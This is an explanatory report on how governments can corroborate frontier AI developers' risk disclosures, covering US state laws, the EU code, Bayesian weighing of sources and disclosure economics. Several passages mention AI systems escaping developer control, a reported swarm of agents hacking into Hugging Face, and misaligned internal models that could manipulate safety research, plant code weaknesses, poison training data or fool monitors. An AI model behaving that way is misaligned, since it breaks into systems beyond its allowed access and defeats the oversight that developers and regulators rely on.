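# Cross-Checking AI Developers' Disclosures: How Governments Can Corroborate Reports on Dual-Use Models

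## What do AI developers report to governments, and how can a report mislead?

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) know far more about their models than governments do. They choose the training data, run the first tests, observe how the model works inside the company and decide when to release it. An official who wants to know whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a power company's network usually has to start from the developer's own account. Such an account is a disclosure, which here means anything a developer tells a government or the public about a model's capabilities, risks, safeguards or incidents. Cross-checking a disclosure means comparing it with evidence from other sources, such as the developer's employees, outside testers, government laboratories, suppliers and companies harmed by an incident.

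Most disclosure rules apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The set of models that qualify changes quickly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, counted Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 among the frontier models of March 2025, and both are now well behind the newest models. Lawmakers need a more stable criterion for statutes, so they mostly define a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it.

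Governments care about these models chiefly because of their dual-use capabilities, which are useful but could also seriously harm security or public safety. For example, a model that can find a flaw in a bank's software can help someone repair the flaw or exploit it. The developer is normally the first to learn that a model has such a capability, and a government that hears late has less time to warn the bank. Bommasani and colleagues found that the industry had not settled on any transparency norms, and that outsiders know too little about several areas, including safety and security practices, pre-release testing, and the models' effects after release.

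### The federal attempt of 2023 and 2024

Mandatory reporting in the United States began with Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Leading developers had already promised to share some safety information, but Bullock argued in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024) that such promises let companies choose what to share and when.

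The order directed the Department of Commerce to collect reports on "dual-use foundation models". According to the department's notice in the Federal Register (2024), a company had to describe its training plans and state who owned and held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and how it protected them. It also had to submit the results of red-team tests, in which specialists attack a model to find its flaws and dangerous abilities. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. A model met the definition if it could, for example, substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make a biological weapon, or automate the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. A model with such abilities met the definition even if its developer had added technical safeguards against misuse.

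The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies a mandatory one-off survey on 26 January 2024, and on 11 September it proposed to make the reporting permanent. Any US company that planned a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations within the next six months would notify the Bureau by email every quarter. The Bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any request for clarification. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

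An official reading the answers could have noticed a question left blank, and the Bureau planned to send incomplete responses back with 14 days to fix them. But a company could omit a dangerous test result without leaving any question blank, and the proposal contained no routine for finding such omissions. The government had the legal power to look for them, because the Defense Production Act, the Korean War statute on which the Bureau relied, lets it inspect a company's records and take sworn testimony.

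The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, objected to using an emergency statute for peacetime data collection. Bullock found no objection to mandatory reporting itself in the developers' public comments. Anthropic asked for two reports a year instead of four, and OpenAI wanted the Bureau to collect only standardised information relevant to national security. Bullock expected the requirement to last unless the next administration scrapped it. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, and no final rule followed.

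### State laws and the European code

Three states have since written reporting duties into law. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied since January 2026, and the other two laws are based on it. According to AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. With each new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic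 risk from models used inside the company.

A single incident counts as "catastrophic" only if a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also take one of a few forms, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

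New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats much of SB 53 word for word, and most of the differences favour the regulator. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each risk. The developer may propose its own timetable for internal-use summaries, as in California, but New York's office must agree to it. To operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement that names its main owners and three people who will answer official questions. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced an enforcement unit on 17 November. But the amended act lowered the maximum fines, according to Morrison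 Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315 (SB 315). Its incident deadline matches New York's, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the fines also match and that the one large addition is a yearly independent audit. In Illinois too, large developers send confidential summaries of internal-use risk every three months, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The starting date is less clear. Skadden says developers file disclosure statements from 1 January 2027, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 for the framework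 and related duties.

The European Union's AI Act binds companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, and imposes extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. A developer that signs it gives the Commission's AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model by the time the model goes on the market. The Code's deadlines for a first incident report depend on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

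| Rules | First incident report | Recipient | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Office within the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | Administering agency and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
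| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also alert the police or another public safety authority within 24 hours. The ordinary deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. California counts from when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois count from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so a company cannot postpone the deadline by prolonging its own inquiry. In California and New York, only large developers can be fined for failing to report, although smaller companies that have trained a frontier model have the same duty to report incidents.

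### Trust but verify

SB 53 follows an approach that Bommasani and colleagues called "trust but verify". They recommended that a state require developers to publish information to clear standards, which draws on the industry's expertise, and also build independent ways to check the safety claims. They wanted legal protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and a system for reporting harm after release.

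In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) set out what officials must decide to put the idea into practice: which companies the law covers, how much detail a framework needs, and how to sort incoming information about incidents. They justify the approach with what they call an evidence dilemma, in which a government that regulates early may entrench bad rules and one that waits may leave people exposed. Disclosure eases the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. For that to work, they write, California needs a stronger supply of evaluation and assessment, enough information about serious incidents, and a way to deal with AI that automates AI research. Two contributors have since joined organisations with a direct stake in the matter. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 study, went to Anthropic,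 and Michael Chen went to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives California's reports.

Critics think California's SB 53 relies too much on trust. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concludes that SB 53 yields "disclosure of intentions", whereas catastrophic risk calls for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance.

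The statute supports the critics on this point. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports, but SB 53 does not empower it to test a model or demand the full assessment behind a summary. The Attorney General can sue, but first needs some reason to suspect a violation. The state's position has since moved towards the critics'. In November 2026 the Governor of California announced recommendations for baseline standards set by the state, mandatory independent testing from training through deployment, and wider incident reporting (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The legislature has yet to act on these proposals.

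### How a disclosure can mislead

A developer might tell a government that its new model cannot break into a well-defended company network without human help. This statement could mislead the official who reads it in at least five ways, only one of which requires anyone to lie.

In the simple case, the developer lies. Its testers watched the model complete such a break-in last month, and the company reported the opposite.

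Selective omission is harder to catch because every sentence in the report can be true. For example, a company might run ten series of tests, see the model fail nine and succeed in the tenth, and report only the nine failures.

A report can also mislead through honest error, most often because of weak elicitation. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test by giving it suitable tools, enough time, clear instructions and repeated attempts. Testers who allow a model ten minutes and no software tools may report that it failed at a task, when a patient attacker with ordinary equipment would have succeeded in using it for that task. Poor testing usually makes a model look less capable than it is, so a government that takes the results at face value will tend to underestimate the danger.

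Test results can also become outdated. Developers keep training a model after they first test it, and may give it new tools. Suppose a company tests a version in March, trains it further and releases it in May. If its report lists the March results under the May model's name, the report describes a system that nobody outside the company will use, even though the results may be accurate for that older version.

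Finally, vague wording can leave a reader with nothing to check. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Whatever the intention, this wording could describe fifty engineers who asked the model for help with code, or many copies of the model that ran experiments overnight with little supervision. Only proof that hardly anyone used the model could show the statement to be wrong.

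Disclosures can be judged on correctness, meaning whether their contents are true, and on completeness, meaning whether they leave out anything that matters. The false denial is incorrect, and so is the claim that rests on weak tests, even though the developer believes it. The report on nine test series out of ten can be correct but still seriously incomplete. Stale results are incorrect if the report attributes them to the new model. If the report openly gives the date and version tested, it still lacks a test of the model on sale. A vague statement has to be made specific before anyone can judge whether it is correct or complete.

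An official can check whether a disclosure is correct by repeating the experiment behind a claim or comparing the claim with a record. The disclosure itself doesn't show that a test is missing, so to check whether it is complete, the official needs someone who knows what else exists, or a list of what the developer should have produced.

The statutes address false statements better than omissions. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both forbid a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, and the word "misleading" may cover some omissions. Both exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This is fair to a company whose careful tests missed something, but its report can still mislead officials. A government that looks only for violations will therefore miss many of the errors that could lead it to a wrong decision. Redactions are a lesser problem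 because readers at least know that something is missing. A developer may redact trade secrets or security details from its published documents, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the full text for five years.

Definitions create larger gaps. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's most dangerous model, the developer could comply with the incident-reporting rule without telling the state, as long as nobody had yet died or been injured. The same condition applies to loss of control over a model. In 2026, companies disclosed dozens of loss-of-control incidents, including one in which a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *What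 Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the state assembly, could not determine whether SB 53 had required a report on any of them. In December, Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would require companies to disclose such incidents and would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. Until the rule changes, the absence of reports to the Office of Emergency Services is weak evidence that no incidents occurred.

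### Models that stay inside the company

Disclosures are hardest to check when they concern models that only the developer uses. Developers increasingly use their best models for AI research before releasing them, or without releasing them at all. Charnock and colleagues concentrate on what they call privileged tasks: research and engineering on new models, generating training data, evaluating other models, and maintaining the systems used for development. They include models that are also sold, if the company uses them for such work. A misaligned or compromised model doing this work could manipulate safety research, plant weaknesses in code or poison its successor's training data. Manipulated safety research matters directly for disclosure because a developer may base its safety claims on research that the model helped to carry out.

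When a model is released, some of its many outside users will notice if it can do something its developer has denied. A model used only inside the company has no outside users, and the main public reporting duty doesn't cover it. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. That leaves the framework's general account of how the company manages internal use, and the summary the company sends to the Office of Emergency Services every three months. The summary is exempt from the state's public records law for good security reasons, but secrecy also keeps it from outside researchers, and quite possibly from the company's own engineers, who might have noticed what it left out.

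The rules leave the content of these reports largely to the developer. California requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the EU Code requires a description of how a model has been used to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what information about internal deployment the developer should disclose. To fill the gap, they propose asking developers how the internal model compares with the public ones in areas such as offensive hacking, and whether it works without human steering for seconds, hours or days. They would also ask what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tried to make the model fool its own monitors. They also propose that developers report scores on standard tests of AI research skill at every major internal update or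 every 90 days, whichever comes sooner, so that each result applies to a recent version.

Companies have reasons to resist reporting. Figures on computing power could reveal a new training run to competitors long before release, and news that one company had shifted much of its capacity to automated research could push its rivals to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would address most of these concerns by publishing only short summaries and sending the detail to regulators or auditors through secure channels. They concede that a company may still not want to report a use that would damage its reputation or alarm the regulator, and that keeping the detail from the public would not prevent the regulator's alarm. They reply that disclosure serves the developer's own interest because it exposes problems before they grow into serious incidents. This argument holds for a company that plans for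 the long term, but is less persuasive for one competing closely with its rivals.

For now, outsiders can examine a developer's internal systems mainly when the developer invites them. David Rein of the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing its AI agents. He found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about, and so could not have included in a quarterly summary.

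## How much does a second source add?

An outside check such as Rein's gives an official a second account to compare with the developer's. Evaluators and employees make mistakes too, so the official has to decide how much the second account should change their view of the first. The official can calculate this with Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, if they can roughly estimate how likely the report was to be wrong before anyone checked it, how often the source raises an alarm about a wrong report, and how often it raises one about a sound report.

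### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative, not estimates of how AI developers, evaluators or employees behave. Suppose that 10% of developers' reports are materially wrong, meaning they contain an error or omission that could change an official's decision. An independent evaluator, an organisation that belongs to neither the developer nor the government, tests models or reviews the developer's evidence. It raises an alarm on 60% of wrong reports and 10% of sound ones. The government also runs a channel for insiders, who are current and former employees and contractors with first-hand knowledge of the developer's work. Insiders raise an alarm on 50% of wrong reports and 5% of sound ones.

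Out of 1,000 reports, 100 are wrong and 900 are sound. The evaluator raises an alarm on 60 of the wrong reports and 90 of the sound ones, which makes 150 alarms. Only 60 of the 150 are right, so if the official consults the evaluator alone and hears an alarm, the chance that the report is wrong is 40%. Bayes' rule puts the same calculation into symbols, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(wrong | alarm) = (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.40

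This calculation divides the share of all reports that are wrong and set off an alarm by the share that set off an alarm. The result is lower than many people expect because sound reports outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so even a careful evaluator produces more false alarms than true ones.

Now the official consults the insiders as well. Assume for the moment that the two sources are independent, so that among wrong reports, and among sound ones, an alarm from the evaluator does not make an alarm from insiders more likely. Of the 60 wrong reports that worried the evaluator, insiders raise an alarm on half, or 30. Of the 90 sound reports that worried the evaluator, they raise an alarm on 5%, or 4.5 on average. When both sources raise an alarm, the chance that the report is wrong is therefore 30 in 34.5, or about 87%.

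| Result, per 1,000 reports | Wrong reports | Sound reports | Chance that the report is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources raise an alarm | 30 | 4.5 | 87% |
| Only the evaluator does | 30 | 85.5 | 26% |
| Only insiders do | 20 | 40.5 | 33% |
| Both stay silent | 20 | 769.5 | 2.5% |

If both sources stay silent, the chance that the report is wrong falls from 10% to about 2.5%. That should reassure the official, although both sources still miss 20 of the 100 wrong reports. Silence from one source also weakens an alarm from the other. When the evaluator raises an alarm, the chance that the report is wrong is 40% if the official has asked nobody else, but 26% if insiders had the chance to object and did not. If nobody who uses the insiders' channel works on the model, the figure stays at 40%, because they could not have seen the problem.

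The calculation is quicker with odds, which also show what makes a source valuable. Before any check, the odds that a report is wrong are 1 to 9. The evaluator is six times as likely to raise an alarm on a wrong report as on a sound one, so its alarm multiplies the odds by six. The insiders' alarm multiplies them by ten. Together, the two alarms raise the odds to 60 to 9, which is again a probability of 87%. In this example, the insiders miss more wrong reports than the evaluator, but their alarm is stronger evidence because they rarely raise it on a sound report.

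The assumed share of wrong reports matters as much as the sources do. If only 1% of reports were wrong, a report that drew two independent alarms would have a 38% chance of being wrong. If 30% were wrong, the chance would be 96%. Two officials who agree on how reliable the evaluator and the insiders are can therefore disagree about a case because one of them trusted the developer more to begin with.

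### When one source repeats another

Most of the gain from the second alarm depends on the insiders judging independently of the evaluator. Suppose that half the time they have no knowledge of their own and repeat the evaluator's conclusion, and the other half they judge for themselves, as before. Of the 60 wrong reports that worried the evaluator, they repeat the alarm on 30 and raise it independently on 15 of the other 30, for a total of 45. Of the 90 sound reports that worried the evaluator, they repeat the alarm on 45 and raise it independently on about two more. When both sources raise the alarm, the chance that the report is wrong is now 45 in 92, or about 49%.

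An official who did not know about the repetition would still believe the figure was 87%. This mistake is called circular reporting, in which an official receives one original claim by several routes and counts it as several confirmations. It contributed to the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. If the insiders only repeated the evaluator, the chance would stay at 40% however many of them called.

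In AI oversight, several sources could easily end up repeating one observation without anyone meaning to deceive. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses reviews that outside evaluators conduct with a developer's cooperation, assumes that evaluators will share their full private findings with relevant staff at the company before they publish, as METR did in its pilots. This lets the company correct errors, but an employee who contacts the government a week later may be passing on what the evaluator found. If a newspaper then quotes the employee and a second agency quotes the newspaper, the official has four documents that are all based on one observation. The official can guard against this by asking each source how and when it learned what it knows. For example, an employee who raised the problem in an internal message in March cannot have taken it from an evaluator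 who arrived in April.

A developer's own documents need the same care, because agreement among documents written by the same company is not corroboration. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that selective disclosure becomes harder to sustain when a model's published description has to agree with its usage policy and licence. That may well be true, since the developer would have to make the same omission in all three documents. The paper also recommends third-party audits, which could provide corroboration.

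Sources can share an error even if they never communicate. Two evaluators in different countries may both underestimate a model because the developer gave them the same restricted version, or because both relied on the same public test. If neither raised an alarm, their agreement would be little stronger evidence than one evaluator's finding. For this reason, a mediocre source with a different method can add more than a good one that depends on the first. In the example, a second alarm from insiders who repeat the evaluator half the time multiplies the odds by only 1.4. Suppose a supplier notices just 20% of wrong reports and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound ones, but judges independently of the evaluator. Its alarm multiplies the odds by four, raising the chance that the report is wrong from 40% to 73%.

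### The cost of false alarms

An official who wants to miss as few wrong reports as possible can act on an alarm from either source. If the sources are independent, this catches 80% of wrong reports: the 60% that the evaluator notices, plus the half of the remaining 40% that the other source notices. It also flags 14.5% of sound reports. Among 100 reports, about 8 alarms are right and 13 are false.

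The evaluator alone would have raised 6 correct alarms and 9 false ones, so the insiders add two correct alarms and four false ones. A third source as accurate as the insiders would add one more correct alarm and about four more false ones. If the official instead waits until both the evaluator and the insiders object, there is less than one false alarm in 100 reports, but seven of the ten wrong reports go unchallenged.

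Which rule is better depends on what is at stake. Following up all 21 alarms to find the 8 that are right makes sense if exposing a wrong report is worth at least 2.6 times the cost of an inquiry. Exposing a report that understates a model's ability to help make a pathogen is easily worth that much when the inquiry consists of a phone call and a request for test records. Following up every alarm is harder to justify if the only available response is to delay a release by two months. The burden of using a second source therefore depends largely on how easily an office can deal with false alarms.

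### When misreporting pays

The example used a fixed error rate of one report in ten. But a developer that expects someone to check its report may write it differently, and this effect could matter more than any single error a check finds.

Let G be what a developer gains by misreporting, such as an earlier release. Let p be the probability that the government detects the misreport, and F the penalty that follows. A developer that cares only about money gains G for certain and expects to lose p × F, so misreporting pays when

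G > p × F

If the evaluator's 60% were the probability of detection, the penalty would have to be at least 1.67 times the gain to deter. Adding insiders would raise that probability to 80% and lower the minimum penalty to 1.25 times the gain, so a second source can substitute for a larger fine.

Current fines are small by this measure. With an 80% chance of detection, California's maximum of $1 million per violation is an expected loss of $800,000. The smallest company that the state counts as a large developer takes in about that much in 14 hours. If fines were the only penalty, misreporting would be profitable whenever it saved the company a day's revenue by bringing a release forward a day. In practice F also includes lost customers, lost government contracts and lawsuits, which may be far larger but are harder to predict.

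Deterrence also depends on how often an alarm leads to a penalty. If the government proves and punishes only half of the misreports that set off an alarm, p falls from 80% to 40%. Deterrence is also weaker if investigations burden honest developers, or if the government treats every alarm as proof of guilt. Suppose every alarm costs the developer F, whether the report is wrong or sound, and call the chance of a false alarm q. An honest developer then expects to lose q × F, so misreporting pays when G > (p − q) × F. With both sources, p − q is 0.80 − 0.145, or about 0.66.

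The developer must also know that checks take place. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an auditor who inspects whether AI companies have removed data from their models, and compares secret inspection plans with announced ones. An auditor who announces how intensively they will inspect can choose that intensity based on how the company is likely to react. For disclosures, this suggests that a government should publicise that it has an insider channel and a testing programme, but keep individual cases confidential.

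Penalties do much less to prevent honest errors. A developer whose weak tests missed a capability did not choose to misreport. A larger fine helps only if it leads the company to test more carefully, and it could instead lead the company to test less.

### What silence reveals

The deterrence condition fits lies best. Omissions raise a different problem, which is what a listener should conclude when someone who knows the truth chooses to say nothing. Economists have worked on this problem since the late 1970s.

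*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller of apples. Buyers know that a box can hold up to 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent or say "at least six", but cannot lie, because buyers will count the apples later and can enforce a guarantee. A seller with seven apples would always say "at least seven", since that fetches a better price. So buyers who hear "at least six" conclude that the box holds exactly six, and buyers who hear nothing conclude that it is empty. The seller foresees this and states the true number.

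Economists call this process unravelling. The seller with the best product discloses first to stand apart, then the second-best has the same reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst stays silent. If unravelling worked for AI, a government could leave disclosure to developers, provided it could verify what they said and assumed the worst about anything they left out.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for "persuasion games," in which an interested party selectively provides data to a decision-maker. One of his examples is a regulated firm and its regulator. He noted that the conclusion holds only if the decision-maker can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know" as well as the facts reported. Otherwise, the interested party can withhold a bad result and appear never to have had one.

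Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only a limited number of facts. The seller reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. A regulator with time to read only ten of a developer's 200 test results is in much the same position as that buyer, which is a good reason for the regulator rather than the developer to choose the ten.

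### Do the assumptions fit AI developers?

Dranove and Jin's survey of the field, *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010), lists eight assumptions behind the basic result. Several fail for AI. One is that quality lies on a single scale, but a dual-use capability is both a selling point and a hazard. Another is that everyone knows the range of qualities on offer, as Grossman's buyers know the size of the box, but nobody knows the limits of what the next model will be able to do. A third is that buyers want every improvement in quality, but many of a chatbot's customers have no particular reason to care whether it could help someone attack a power company. Three other assumptions deserve a closer look because a second source can partly make up for their failure.

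Unravelling depends, among other things, on the seller having complete information and the buyer knowing it. *Certification Design with Common Values* cites a 1985 result by the economist Ronald Dye that if some sellers do not know their own quality, those with bad news can hide among them. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* likewise finds that unravelling stops when the listener is unsure what the speaker knows. Governments face this uncertainty with AI developers. A company that reports nothing about pathogens may have run the test and disliked the result, or may never have run it.

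An insider can help even without knowing the test result. Suppose 100 developers are silent about pathogens. Of these, 80 never ran the test, and the other 20 ran it and found something alarming. Based on silence alone, the chance that any one of them has an alarming result is 20%. If an employee confirms that their company ran the test, the chance for that company rises to nearly 100%, because a company with a reassuring result would have published it.

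A complete list of tests would do the same job. *Persuasion without Commitment* shows that if the listener knows the maximum number of experiments someone could have run, that person can prove they are hiding nothing by reporting that many outcomes. An official who knows that a developer ran ten series of tests will notice if the report covers only nine. Without such a list, a disclosure duty may discourage testing. Dranove and Jin describe economic models in which mandatory disclosure leads companies to collect less information, and give the example of a drug maker that limits its studies of side effects. California's requirement to summarise "any assessment" of internal-use risk gives developers a similar incentive to assess less, although a developer that skips an assessment promised in its published framework still breaks the law.

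Another assumption is that disclosure costs nothing. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full disclosure remains possible when costs are small enough never to exceed the value of the worst information. But an AI developer that reports a dangerous capability may greatly weaken its competitive position. Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) cites Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased Mythos Preview model had found serious flaws in widely used software. The warning helped defenders but also advertised a technical advance, and OpenAI's chief executive called it "fear-based marketing".

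In Ding's model, a laboratory with verifiable evidence of a hazard can warn the public, but a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. The laboratories with the most valuable leads have the most to lose, so they stay silent more often. With Ding's illustrative numbers, 18% of advanced laboratories with such evidence publish it, compared with 28% of the others, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. When Ding adds a confidential channel that the rival cannot observe, reporting rises to 31% among advanced laboratories and 33% among the others, and the rival speeds up after only 8% of the remaining public warnings. The percentages apply only within the model, but the mechanism is plausible, and it means that voluntary public warnings are least likely to come from the developers whose models matter most. Ding recommends confidential, mandatory logs of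 evaluations, held by an oversight body or an outside evaluator. These logs would also supply the missing list of tests.

The remaining assumption is that the listener draws the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory with 324 participants. In each round, a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or said nothing, and a receiver guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. In theory, every sender with a 2 or higher should report it. Senders reported 4s and 5s more than 90% of the time, but only 44.5% of 2s and 11% of 1s.

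Keeping quiet about a 2 was more profitable than reporting it, because receivers were not suspicious enough. In a version with numbers up to 10, receivers who heard nothing guessed 3.4 on average, but the real numbers averaged 2.6. Their guesses improved when they learned the real number after every round. Officials who read AI disclosures rarely get such feedback, because an omission may come to light years later or never. A second source that sometimes reveals what a silent developer knew would provide some of that feedback.

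An official who is suspicious of a developer's silence also needs the power to act on that suspicion. In Grossman's model, buyers pay less for an unlabelled box. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power, so a developer loses little if the office assumes the worst.

### Several sources with interests of their own

So far the evaluator and the insiders have differed from the developer only in accuracy, but real sources also have their own interests. A rival company may want the government to restrict a competitor, and an employee may own shares that would lose value if the government delayed a release.

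Conflicting interests help when sources can prove what they say. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate a condition from earlier work: the whole truth comes out if, whatever the truth is, at least one source wants it known. A developer wants it known when its model is safe, and a rival or a worried employee wants it known when the model is more dangerous than reported. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, add that competition between sources is not generally enough if the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, but can work if the sources' interests are sufficiently opposed. An official new to AI should therefore care more about whether the sources' aims conflict than about how many sources there are.

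Often a source cannot prove what it reports, so the official has only its word. Economists call this cheap talk. If a developer always wants the risk to look a little lower than it is, the official will adjust for that, the developer will expect the adjustment, and only rough statements will remain believable. Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, studied a decision-maker who hears from two experts in turn, both of whom know the truth exactly. They found that when both experts are biased in the same direction, the decision-maker learns no more than from the less biased expert alone. In one of their examples, the truth can lie anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1 and both experts push upwards. The decision-maker learns only which of four ranges the truth falls in, and the widest range covers two-thirds of the scale.

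Two experts with opposite biases are more useful to a decision-maker than either alone, unless both are extreme. If a developer would call any model safe and a rival would call any model dangerous, an official learns nothing from hearing both. Krishna and Morgan also note that a second expert helps the decision-maker if neither expert knows that the other is giving advice. A confidential channel for insiders partly meets this condition, because a developer writing its report cannot be sure whether an employee has already used it.

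The results are more hopeful when the official has several questions to settle. Battaglini (2002) proved in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that with more than one sender and more than one dimension of uncertainty, the decision-maker can generally learn everything, however large the conflicts of interest. An earlier version of the paper gives a sufficient condition, roughly that the senders' biases point in different directions and do not lie along the same line.

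Suppose an official wants to rate a model's biological risk and its cyber risk, each out of ten. The developer wants both ratings to look low but has no reason to mislead anyone about the gap between them. An employee on the biology team exaggerates biological risk, perhaps to win resources for the team, but has no stake in the cyber rating. The official asks the employee for the cyber rating, and the answer is 3. The official then asks the developer how much higher the biological rating is, and the answer is 4. Adding the two gives a biological rating of 7, which neither source would have given honestly if asked directly.

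This is a useful way to decide whom to ask about what, but the theory assumes that the experts know the truth and that the decision-maker knows each expert's bias. A developer with weak tests does not know the truth, and an official can seldom tell whether an employee has a grudge, shares in the company or both. The sources that most want a danger known may also lack evidence of it. A rival has a strong motive to expose a competitor's hidden model but has probably never seen it, while the employees who work with it every day may have the most to lose by speaking.

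## Has cross-checking exposed false reports in other industries?

Theory cannot establish how often real sources have both a motive to contradict a false report and the evidence to do it, and AI regulation is too new to provide an answer. But pollution regulators, investors and weapons inspectors have compared official accounts with other evidence for decades, and researchers have measured the results in a few cases.

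### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and send the results to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under the original rules, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, would have cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were probably skipping measurements and inventing the numbers.

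Working with the Board, the researchers randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and placed them under new rules for two years. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, so the plant could no longer choose a lenient one. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

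Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants still audited under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particles in chimney gases, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 59% above the limit and only 19% in that band. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The new rules reduced such false readings by about 80%, to roughly one in 20.

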